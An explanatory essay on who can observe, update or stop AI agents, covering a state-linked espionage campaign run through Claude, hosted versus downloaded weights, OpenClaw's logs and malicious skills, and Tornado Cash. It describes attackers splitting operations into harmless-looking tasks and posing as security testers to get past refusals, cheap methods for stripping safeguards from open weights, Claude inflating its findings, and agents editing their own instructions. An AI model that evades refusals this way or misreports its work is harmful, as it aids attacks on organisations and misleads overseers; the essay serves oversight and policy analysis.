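Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Human operators chose the targets, and software they had built split each operation into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, but each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences.

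Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from finding a weakness to using it. In one example, the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its findings.

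The estimate describes how the system ran after people had built it. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that humans did the hardest part, which was building the software. Klein still thinks the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who heads another Anthropic team, testified that an automated detection system alerted staff within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, staff investigated how far the campaign extended, closed accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They also gave technical traces of the attacks to partners, including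 other AI developers, who could then look for the same group.

Anthropic's usage logs also helped identify the hackers. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein offered this only as supporting evidence, alongside similarities to earlier Chinese operations and other signs he would not disclose.

### What outsiders could check

Security researchers complained that they could verify very little of this. Reports on hacking usually include indicators of compromise, but Anthropic's had none. These are traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said the report contained nothing that defenders could act on, and Klein replied that the company was sharing indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity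 agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had intervened.

Anthropic also misstated the attack's speed at first. The shorter announcement that accompanied the report gave it as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic uses the speed as evidence that the model was working without close human direction. The corrected figure still supports this, because a person can't type several requests a second, but only Anthropic has the logs behind either figure.

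A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives outsiders more usable information. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes a Russia-linked espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that this report does include indicators of compromise and that security experts largely applauded it. But Anthropic's report gives no overall figures for misuse, so readers cannot tell how common such cases are.

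Evidence from other organisations supports parts of the 2026 report. Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods in July. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network posting fake grassroots support for Kenyan politicians, and researchers who track Russian propaganda tipped Anthropic off about an operation in the Central African Republic.

### What the host sees

The host receives the prompts, the model's outputs and the tool results that the harness sends back. In the hacking campaign, Anthropic received the names of targets and some of the stolen data, because the hackers had Claude sort it.

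The host sees less of what an agent's tools do. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Claude's command-line and browser tools run in the customer's environment, so Anthropic receives only what the customer's software returns. If the customer uses Anthropic's service for running code, the code runs on Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic can keep the data for up to 30 days. A developer who wants the host to be able to investigate an agent can therefore run more of its tools on the host's systems.

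Even with a full set of prompts and outputs, the host can't be sure what happened elsewhere. The customer controls the harness and could send back false results. Claude's own reports of success were also sometimes false. To confirm that someone has broken into a company, an investigator usually needs evidence from that company's systems. Anthropic says it can't see influence operations, such as networks of fake news sites, once they go live, and that it then relies on public reporting and other companies' data.

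A host also cannot monitor an attacker who switches to another company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers had used a hosted American model when they could have built one in-house that nobody was watching. She suspected that they wanted to be seen. They may instead have found Claude better at the job, but a more cautious group would have used a model outside Anthropic's view, and Anthropic would not have detected the campaign.

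The account holder is also not always the person sending the requests. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, so the attacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. Anthropic also reports that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One batch contained working passwords for a Russian government database. These customers had not chosen Anthropic and probably did not know it would receive their requests.

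### What the host can do, and how fast

The host can cut off an account at its next request, but finding the right account in time is harder. The 2025 campaign went unnoticed for up to two weeks, whereas one criminal in the 2026 report went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Attackers can also return through other accounts. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Nor does a ban remove the access hackers already have to victims' systems. The group behind the 2025 campaign seems to have passed its access to some of those systems to other teams, who could continue without Claude.

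New filters take longer because the company must build them and check that they don't block too much legitimate work. A strict filter is especially likely to block security testers, since they send many of the same requests as attackers. The filters are usually classifiers, programs that examine requests and answers for signs of misuse, and once running they cover every customer. Two months after discovering the campaign, Anthropic had improved its existing classifiers but was still prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early.

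Filters can at least make a model less useful to people who misuse it. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, by collecting its answers. The safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

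A host can also withdraw a model or return to an earlier version, within hours if necessary. OpenAI began rolling back an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, three days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users too much. Withdrawing or rolling back a model affects every customer, so a host is unlikely to do it over one group of hackers. Training the model to refuse a new kind of request is more precise but usually takes weeks or longer, and people may still find a way to deceive it.

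Warning victims is the only response that can limit damage already done, because victims can then change their passwords and shut the intruders out. The host can warn a victim as soon as it knows who to contact, and the prompts often contain the victim's name. In 2025 Anthropic warned victims during the ten-day inquiry, though how much this helped depended on what each organisation did next.

Once someone has downloaded an agent's weights, a warning is the only one of these measures that still has any effect. The developer also can't see the prompts, so it can't learn the victim's name from them.

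### Zero-retention contracts

A company that hosts a model's weights may still have no records to investigate. Many banks and other regulated businesses want zero data retention, which means the host deletes each prompt and response once it has answered. Anthropic offers this for most of its models.

The host can still run a filter on each request as it arrives. Even under zero-retention contracts, Anthropic keeps the filter's results and may keep the text of flagged exchanges for up to two years, but it loses the context from unflagged requests. Suppose an attacker sends 400 requests in separate conversations, and only the last one triggers the filter. With ordinary retention, an investigator could read the other 399 and perhaps find the names of earlier victims, but with zero retention those requests would not be available.

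This would have been a serious loss in the 2025 campaign, because the individual tasks looked harmless. Anthropic gives the same reason for withdrawing the option from its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on 9 June 2026, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days because espionage campaigns become visible only across many requests. Thirty days would just have covered the 2025 campaign, which took two weeks to detect and ten days to investigate.

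Business customers objected, and Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement within three months, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets eligible customers store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. They must still let Anthropic's automated systems check the records for misuse, according to The Stack. Any resulting alert goes to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

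In August, OpenAI was testing a different arrangement, described in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It also looks for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps control of the records, but the alert goes to OpenAI as a narrowly defined signal that does not reveal the prompts or responses.

Who receives the alert matters. If thieves are using a bank's stolen key, the bank needs to know, and it can read its own records immediately. But if the customer is the attacker, an alert sent only to the customer warns the attacker. Restricting the system to approved organisations makes it less likely that a customer is an attacker. OpenAI's version would give the host a reason to close the account, but without the prompts the host might not know whom the attacker had targeted.

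### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A zero-retention contract relies on the host keeping its promise. The host still handles readable text, which a dishonest employee might copy or a government might demand. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024, so that its own staff cannot read what customers send. The system runs models too large for a phone. If a user asks for a summary of a long email thread, for example, the request goes through these steps:

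1. The phone obtains a signed statement from each available server identifying the software that the server is running. A key built into the server's hardware produces the signature.
2. The phone looks for that software's fingerprint in a public, append-only log. If the fingerprint isn't there, the phone will not send the server any data.
3. The phone encrypts the emails so that only the approved servers can read them. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address from Apple. An anonymous, blind-signed token shows that the request is legitimate.
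4. The server decrypts the emails, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes everything. Its software gives administrators no way to log in and look, and only a fixed set of technical measurements can leave the machine.

Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can check whether it works as described. Users must still trust Apple to some extent, since it makes both the phones and the servers' chips. But Apple could not easily start reading requests without changing software that others can examine.

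If a hacking agent ran on a system like this, the host would have almost nothing to investigate. It could refuse tokens to a particular customer, but without prompts to examine, it would not know which one. It also could not warn victims, because it would never learn who they were. The host could still replace the model or add a filter inside the server that refuses dangerous requests. But the filter would have difficulty detecting a campaign split into harmless-looking tasks, because the server keeps nothing from one request to the next.

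This is a good trade for summarising email, where users gain a lot of privacy and there is little scope for harm. An agent that can run commands on other people's computers is a harder case. A host could modify the design so that the servers store a little information about each customer and send out a limited alert, and researchers could read the published software to see exactly what the alert revealed. This would restore some ability to close accounts but reduce privacy somewhat.

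### Surveillance and power in a few companies

The access that lets a host investigate a hacker also lets it read other customers' prompts, which contain medical questions, business plans and unpublished code. Only a few companies run the most capable models, and they decide what counts as misuse and whose account to close. Outsiders mostly have to accept these companies' description of what happened. For example, the charge against China in the 2025 report rests partly on evidence that Anthropic has not released.

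The companies also have an interest in how people read these reports. The Stack reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Without open models, more people would have to depend on hosts such as Anthropic. The 2025 report also argues that Claude's abilities are crucial for defending against the attacks it describes. These interests are a reason to want someone else to check the details, though they don't make the campaign doubtful.

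Companies that host models can limit their own access to users' conversations. Anthropic says that by default no employee can read the conversations it retains from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Some business customers can get their own access logs, which is better protection because they don't have to rely on Anthropic to check itself.

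Customers can also push back, as they did over the 30-day rule, but the ones who won that concession were large organisations. The new arrangement does not cover people with ordinary subscriptions, whose conversations Anthropic already retained. The concession also weakened oversight by moving records out of the host's reach.

Defenders of hosting point out that the public would know even less without it. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, said after the September 2026 report that people knew about these attacks only because Anthropic had investigated them. Looking for misuse and reporting it brings a company worse headlines than not looking, and Agranovich warned that companies will stop publishing such findings unless someone encourages or requires them to continue.

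Requiring disclosure would address much of the objection about secrecy. A regulator, or the outside assessors that some AI companies now allow in, could examine the logs behind a figure such as 80 to 90 per cent without publishing anything useful to attackers. Disclosure would do less to address concerns about privacy, because a regulator with access to the logs is one more organisation that can read customers' prompts.

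## OpenClaw and agents that run on downloaded weights

Anthropic could cut off the hackers in 2025 because their agent had to reach Claude over a network. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without an account, and the harness doesn't have to depend on a company either. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's own computer, works with hosted or local weights.

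### How OpenClaw works and what it records

A program called the Gateway connects OpenClaw's parts. Suppose a user asks the assistant on Telegram to move a dentist's appointment. The Gateway checks that the user has approved this sender, finds the earlier conversation and sends it to the model with the assistant's standing instructions. It then runs the model's tool calls, such as one to open the calendar, and saves the results. OpenClaw warns that these tools run directly on the computer unless the user sets up a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

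Users extend the assistant with skills, which are folders containing a text file of instructions on how and when the model should use particular tools (ClawBeat, *I Tested ClawHub Skills for OpenClaw*, 2026). Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, a public registry. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls agents of this type insecure by default because they combine four properties that are manageable separately: they read untrusted material, continue tasks without waiting for approval, accept extensions, and often have access to files and passwords.

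According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, each agent has a database file on the machine that runs the Gateway. Part of it holds settings and counters that change constantly. The rest is a transcript of the conversation and tool calls, and OpenClaw only adds to this transcript.

That rule applies only to how OpenClaw itself writes the file. The computer's owner can open the database with other software and change an entry, or delete the whole file, and an agent that runs commands on that machine may be able to do the same. As with a hash chain, an outsider can rely on the transcript only if someone other than the owner holds an earlier copy or fingerprint of it.

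Logs of scheduled jobs also lose old entries automatically once they pass 2 megabytes or 2,000 lines, according to *Append-Only JSONL Pattern*, a community guide. A job that wrote one line a minute would reach the line limit in about 33 hours. Agentway, another guide, notes that the agent can rewrite the file that holds its standing instructions. Unless the user keeps old versions of that file, an investigator may be unable to tell which instructions applied on the day of an incident.

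### What security researchers found in 2026

The first large batch of flaws became public in February. *15 OpenClaw Security Flaws Disclosed* (Pandagle, 2026) reports one critical, nine serious and five moderate flaws in the checks that decide who may give an agent instructions.

Skills have been a more persistent problem. In June, Manifold Security examined 1,508 skills on ClawHub and found 23 that outsiders had published under official-looking names. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能* reports no evidence of malicious code in them. ClawHub tightened its naming rules the same day and removed all 23 within two days.

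Other publishers were malicious. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and added password-stealing code only later, so a user who inspected the skill before installing it would have found nothing wrong. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported that the security company Acronis had counted more than 575 OpenClaw skills that infected users' Windows and macOS computers.

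The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, two of them serious and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). By September the developers had fixed all the flaws that needed action. One lesson for stopping agents is that if a user withdraws a permission during a long task, the task must lose it immediately, which requires checking permissions at each step.

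Version 2.0, released in August, added a dedicated store for passwords and a sandbox for untrusted code. But the store does not encrypt the passwords on disk, and the sandbox is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises a report by The Register.

All these repairs reach only the people who install them, and they don't automatically reach related projects. Li and colleagues list 30 other agents of the same general type, including one for older phones and several for tiny embedded chips. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) points out that within hours a developer can turn an existing harness into an agent that behaves differently, far too fast for any licensing scheme to track.

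### Who can observe, update or stop the agent

In the table, a local harness or local weights run on machines that the user or deployer controls. A company runs a remote harness or hosted weights for the user or deployer.

| | Hosted weights | Local weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Local harness** | *Example:* OpenClaw connected to Claude. The user can read the full record, and the host can read the text going into and out of the model. The user updates the harness and the host updates the model. Either can stop the agent. | *Example:* OpenClaw running a downloaded model. Only the user can read the record, update the harness or the model, or stop the agent. |
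| **Remote harness** | *Example:* a coding agent on a company's website. The companies running the harness and the model can read the records, update their own parts and stop the agent. The user sees what the service displays and can stop a task if it offers a way to. | *Example:* a rented agent service that calls a shop's own model. The service can read the tool calls, update the harness and stop the agent. The shop can read what reaches its model, replace the weights or disconnect them. |

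Websites and other services that the agent contacts can also observe and refuse the requests they receive, in all four cases.

A user can switch fairly easily from a hosted model to a downloaded one. If Anthropic closes the account of someone running OpenClaw with Claude, that person can connect the same harness, with the same skills and passwords, to a downloaded model. The company hosting a model can therefore stop an agent only if the user has no adequate alternative.

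Control also matters more than physical location. OpenClaw's Gateway can run on a remote server that the user rents. The records are then stored there, so an investigator who seized the user's laptop might find none of them. Many people also use downloadable models through a hosting company, which can read requests and close accounts much as Anthropic can.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

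Published model weights are files that anyone can copy and run on machines with no internet connection. According to Forkast, the weights of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. If Moonshot deleted the original, existing copies would still work.

Releasing a safer version does not replace the copies users have already downloaded. Each user decides whether to download the new version, and a user who wants the dangerous behaviour has good reason not to.

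People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards trained into them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on examples of such requests being answered can make a model answer new ones too. A method called LoRA reduces the computation needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a much smaller set of added numbers, which for many models takes a single graphics processor. Another technique finds the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it.

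The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that it takes a few thousand dollars of computing to strip the safeguards from one of the most capable downloadable models, made by the Chinese company Zhipu. Filters around the model are even easier to remove, because whoever runs the weights can leave them out. A review of open-weight model safety by Casper and colleagues, quoted by Hu and Rong, concludes that these models "can be modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly."

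### What Moonshot removed before release

The developer still controls what goes into the weights before publication. Moonshot used this control with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

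Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The agent receives the program's source code, a short hint and the working program with its defences switched on. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the removal and 33.3 per cent for the older K3.

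The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it reversed only about a sixth of the roughly 57 points that the full training had gained over K3. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which most users want from the model. Removing more might therefore have made K3.1 Pro worse at ordinary work.

Removing knowledge from a model should last longer than training it to refuse, because restoring the knowledge takes suitable training material as well as computing time. But much of that material is public, and an agent with web access can look up a technique it never learned.

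Moonshot says it does not want downloadable models to push AI's hacking ability past its current limit. Maier reports the company's claim that proprietary models released at least three months before K3.1 Pro are still better at hacking. Moonshot also expects open access to help defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review. This is a serious argument, but it compares only the models' skill and leaves out that proprietary models come with a host that can filter requests and close accounts, while K3.1 Pro does not.

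On the same test, Moonshot scored DeepSeek's downloadable V4.1-Flash at 85.7 per cent, higher than the trimmed Kimi. This weakens the case for trimming Kimi further, because attackers already had a better model. But DeepSeek could point to Moonshot's models to make the same argument against trimming its own.

Developers can also delay releasing a model's weights. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, did this with GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay helps if defenders use the time to repair their software, but that time is short. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that downloadable models trail the leading ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

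### The House report on Chinese models

American companies already depend on some of these models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding agent. They warned that if Chinese models become entrenched, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

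IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so their licence spending would not have revealed this use.

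The chairs base their estimate on the case of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is weaker for a single company's AI model, since software can be replaced without physical work on cell towers. The report itself estimates that replacing a model takes months. DoorDash estimated six months for one model built into a larger system.

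The estimate of years is more plausible for the whole economy, because somebody would first have to find the models. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that other firms buy, and those firms may never learn where the model came from. The report's recommendations include a section headed "Know What Is Running". A record of each model's origin would be useful even to people who don't share the chairs' suspicion of China.

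IANS reports that the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company runs the models on American servers. The remaining risk is that the model behaves badly in ways that ordinary tests miss. Local weights help with that problem in one respect, because American researchers can examine them for as long as they like.

### The case for keeping weights local

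In their July letter to DoorDash, the House chairs acknowledge that companies choose these models for competitive performance, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). There is also a case for local weights on oversight grounds.

A deployer that runs its own model can decide what to record and how long to keep it. A hospital, for example, could keep every prompt for ten years without letting another company read its patients' details.

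The deployer can also keep using the same version of a model. If a bank tests a model for six months and approves it for checking loan applications, it can go on using that model. If the bank used a hosted model instead, the host might update or retire it, and the bank would then have to test the replacement. The saved copy can also help settle a complaint years later, because the bank can run the disputed decision again.

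Finally, a supplier cannot take back weights that a user has downloaded. A host can raise its prices, go bankrupt or close an account by mistake. The House report notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could deprive Airbnb of future versions of Qwen, but the copies it already runs would keep working.

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, makes a broader version of this case. It argues that open weights divide control among several parties, and that the law should hold each responsible for the choices it controls. Model developers would answer for testing and release, repositories for showing where a file came from, product builders for permissions and logs, and users for deliberate misuse. The essay compares this to the rules for cars,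 under which manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and bars can be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk.

On this view, rules that only the largest AI companies can meet would leave everyone else dependent on systems they cannot inspect. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter defending open weights. Under the essay's proposal, a government could block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence that any downloadable model made such harm much easier, but expected that one eventually would.

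The essay accepts that releasing weights is effectively irreversible and calls this the strongest argument against its position. The benefits to oversight also depend on the deployer's honesty. A bank that runs its own agent can keep records for ten years and stay on one version of a model, but it can also delete those records or keep using a version with a known fault. Local control therefore works best when the deployer already answers to a regulator, and it offers little protection against criminals.

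### Replaying a disputed refund

Suppose that in March an online shop's agent refused to refund a cracked teapot. The customer, who has a Polish name, believes the agent treats foreign names with more suspicion. An auditor takes up the complaint in September.

If the shop runs local weights and has kept good records, the auditor can proceed like this:

1. Calculate the fingerprint of the stored weights and compare it with the one recorded in March, to confirm that this is the same model.
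2. Restore the harness, standing rules and settings that applied in March.
3. Give the model the stored text of the conversation, along with the results that its tools returned at the time. The auditor must not let it call the real tools, because the order database has changed since then and a successful refund request would move real money.
4. Run the decision 100 times, then change only the customer's name and run it another 100 times.

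If the agent refuses 90 times under the Polish name and 40 times under an English one, the name very probably affected the decision. If it refuses about 90 times under both names, the complaint looks weaker, though the auditor should try several other names before dismissing it.

With hosted weights, step 1 is impossible because the host keeps the weights private. If the host still offers a version with the same name and date, the auditor can do the remaining steps but must trust that the host hasn't changed anything, including any filters around the model. If the host has retired the model, the auditor can do the test only if the host kept a copy and will run it. A contract could require the host to do both. If the host doesn't, the auditor can read the March record but cannot test what would have happened under another name.

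The auditor needs many runs because a model can give different answers to the same text. The model builds its answer one piece at a time, giving every possible next piece a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "refuse" has a probability of 60 per cent and "approve" 40 per cent, two identical runs will disagree almost half the time. The auditor can prevent such disagreements by reusing the random numbers from March, if the shop saved the seed that generated them, or by always taking the most probable piece.

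Even then the runs may differ, because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but a model performs billions of such operations. The order can change with the type of chip, the software version, and how many other requests the machine is processing at once.

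The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But if "refuse" and "approve" are almost equally likely, one can change which word the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards follows from that choice. An auditor with the weights can reduce the problem by using the same type of machine and running one request at a time, but can't control either condition on a host's busy servers.

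Decisions made by a long-running assistant such as OpenClaw can also be difficult to replay. When a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenClaw condenses the older part into a summary, and the model bases later decisions on that summary. An auditor must replay those decisions from the summary the model received, even if the original messages are still on file.

If the shop deleted a line from the March conversation, a replay will show how the model responds to the edited version, and a consistent result in 100 runs will make the false record look more convincing. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the record is intact before drawing conclusions from a replay.

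### Who can stand in for the host

If nobody hosts the model, the deployer is the most obvious substitute for a host. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that before connecting an agent to real data, an organisation decide who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. Following this advice would give a regulator someone to question at Airbnb, but it would not help when the deployer is the attacker.

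The services an agent uses can enforce limits such as Railway's 48-hour delay wherever the weights run, but each service sees only its own part of the agent's work. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic could link the attacks on about 30 targets because it received all the requests. If the hackers had used local weights, each target would have seen only the attack on itself.

The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy of the model, no host would have received requests that could link the break-ins, and the banks would have had to compare their own records to find the connection.

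Registries and licences offer some control over honest users. ClawHub removed the 23 misleading skills in just two days, but delisting a skill does not delete the copies people have installed. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large businesses that host the model for others to sign a separate agreement, which could require them to monitor misuse. This requirement does not apply to companies that use the model internally, and criminals would ignore it.

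Computing suppliers can do more, at least for the largest models. K3's 1.4 terabytes are far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so most people who want to run it at a useful speed will have to rent machines. The supplier knows who pays and can switch the machines off. But it does not usually inspect what its customers run, and doing so would raise the same privacy objections as reading prompts. It would also need a reason to suspect a particular customer, which would probably come from a victim or the police.

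Even this control does not work on smaller models. Hu and Rong give the example of a compressed model with 27 billion weights running on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, where no computing supplier would notice it. They add that an agent running in a data centre can move to such a machine when someone puts pressure on the supplier. A court that identifies the machine's owner can still order them to turn it off. For some software, though, no one has the control needed to obey such an order.

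## Tornado Cash and software that nobody can switch off

Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, is software that nobody can switch off. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its core programs. Two years later the US government imposed sanctions on it because North Korean hackers were using it, but the programs kept running.

### How the pools work

A blockchain is a public ledger kept by a network of independent computers. As Judge Don Willett explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), it permanently shows each payment's sender, recipient and amount. The ledger lists addresses instead of names, but anyone who learns who owns an address can look up that person's other payments.

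A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Each Tornado Cash pool is a smart contract that accepts deposits of one size only. Suppose Anna wants to move 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, without revealing its source:

1. Anna's computer generates a random secret and calculates a fingerprint of it.
2. She sends the fingerprint and 100 ether to the pool, which adds the fingerprint to its list of deposits.
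3. Some time later, her computer produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that she knows the secret behind one of the listed fingerprints without revealing which one.
4. The pool checks the proof and sends 100 ether to a new address of Anna's choice.

The ledger shows the deposit and the withdrawal but nothing that connects them. If five people have each deposited 100 ether, an observer has a one-in-five chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit.

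Ethereum charges a fee for each transaction. If Anna sends money from her old address to the new one to cover the fee, she exposes the link between them. She can avoid this by using a relayer, a third party who pays the fee and keeps a small part of the withdrawal.

At first, the developers could update the pools. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a "trusted setup ceremony" that made at least twenty contracts, including the pools, permanently unchangeable. Users no longer had to trust the developers not to rewrite a pool and take the deposits, but this also left the developers unable to repair a faulty pool or shut out a thief.

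Other parts, including the register of relayers, could still be changed. Holders of a token called TORN can vote on new projects and some optional features, but not on the pools.

### Sanctions on a program

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. According to WorldECR (2025), OFAC claimed that criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million allegedly stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions covered the project's website and 37 smart contracts.

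Six users of Tornado Cash sued. One had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him. Another had started using it after learning that someone had linked his cryptocurrency activity to his physical address.

The main sanctions law, from 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The trial judge sided with the Treasury and compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone who puts in money. In November 2024 three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit disagreed, noting that nobody could switch off the pools, whereas a vending machine's owner can unplug it. They held that property must be something a person can own, which requires some control over it. Since nobody could change the pools or keep anyone out of them, the judges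 concluded that the pools were not property and OFAC could not block them.

The judges also noted that the sanctions had not stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money, while law-abiding Americans needed a licence to retrieve theirs. The judges acknowledged the danger of leaving such technology outside OFAC's authority, but said that updating the law was a job for Congress.

The ruling covers only the unchangeable contracts. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* argues that the same reasoning would not protect the many projects whose organisers keep some control. This gives developers a perverse incentive to give up the ability to correct their programs, because keeping it makes the programs easier to sanction.

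The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025). The following month a federal judge in Texas permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing them, as Keely (2025) reported in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*. One of the founders, Roman Semenov, remained under sanctions personally, according to OFAC's notice (2025).

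Giving up control of the pools did not protect the founders from prosecution. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Neither case stopped the pools. Hu and Rong call this an "incapacitation gap", where the authorities can identify and punish someone who cannot alter the program.

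### What the sanctions still achieved

Most users left Tornado Cash after the sanctions, even though nobody could switch the software off. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) counted deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains where it ran. Within a month of the sanctions, weekly activity had fallen by more than 90 per cent on all three. On Ethereum, deposits alone had averaged more than 3,800 a week, but deposits and withdrawals together later settled in the low hundreds. Departures can lead to more departures, because a pool with fewer users hides each of them less well.

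Much of the pressure came through companies and people whom the law could still reach. GitHub, which hosted the project's code, took it down for a time. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, froze the USDC held at the sanctioned addresses. It could do this even though nobody could change the pools' programs, because it had kept the power to freeze its own token anywhere. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money can also refuse coins that have come through a pool.

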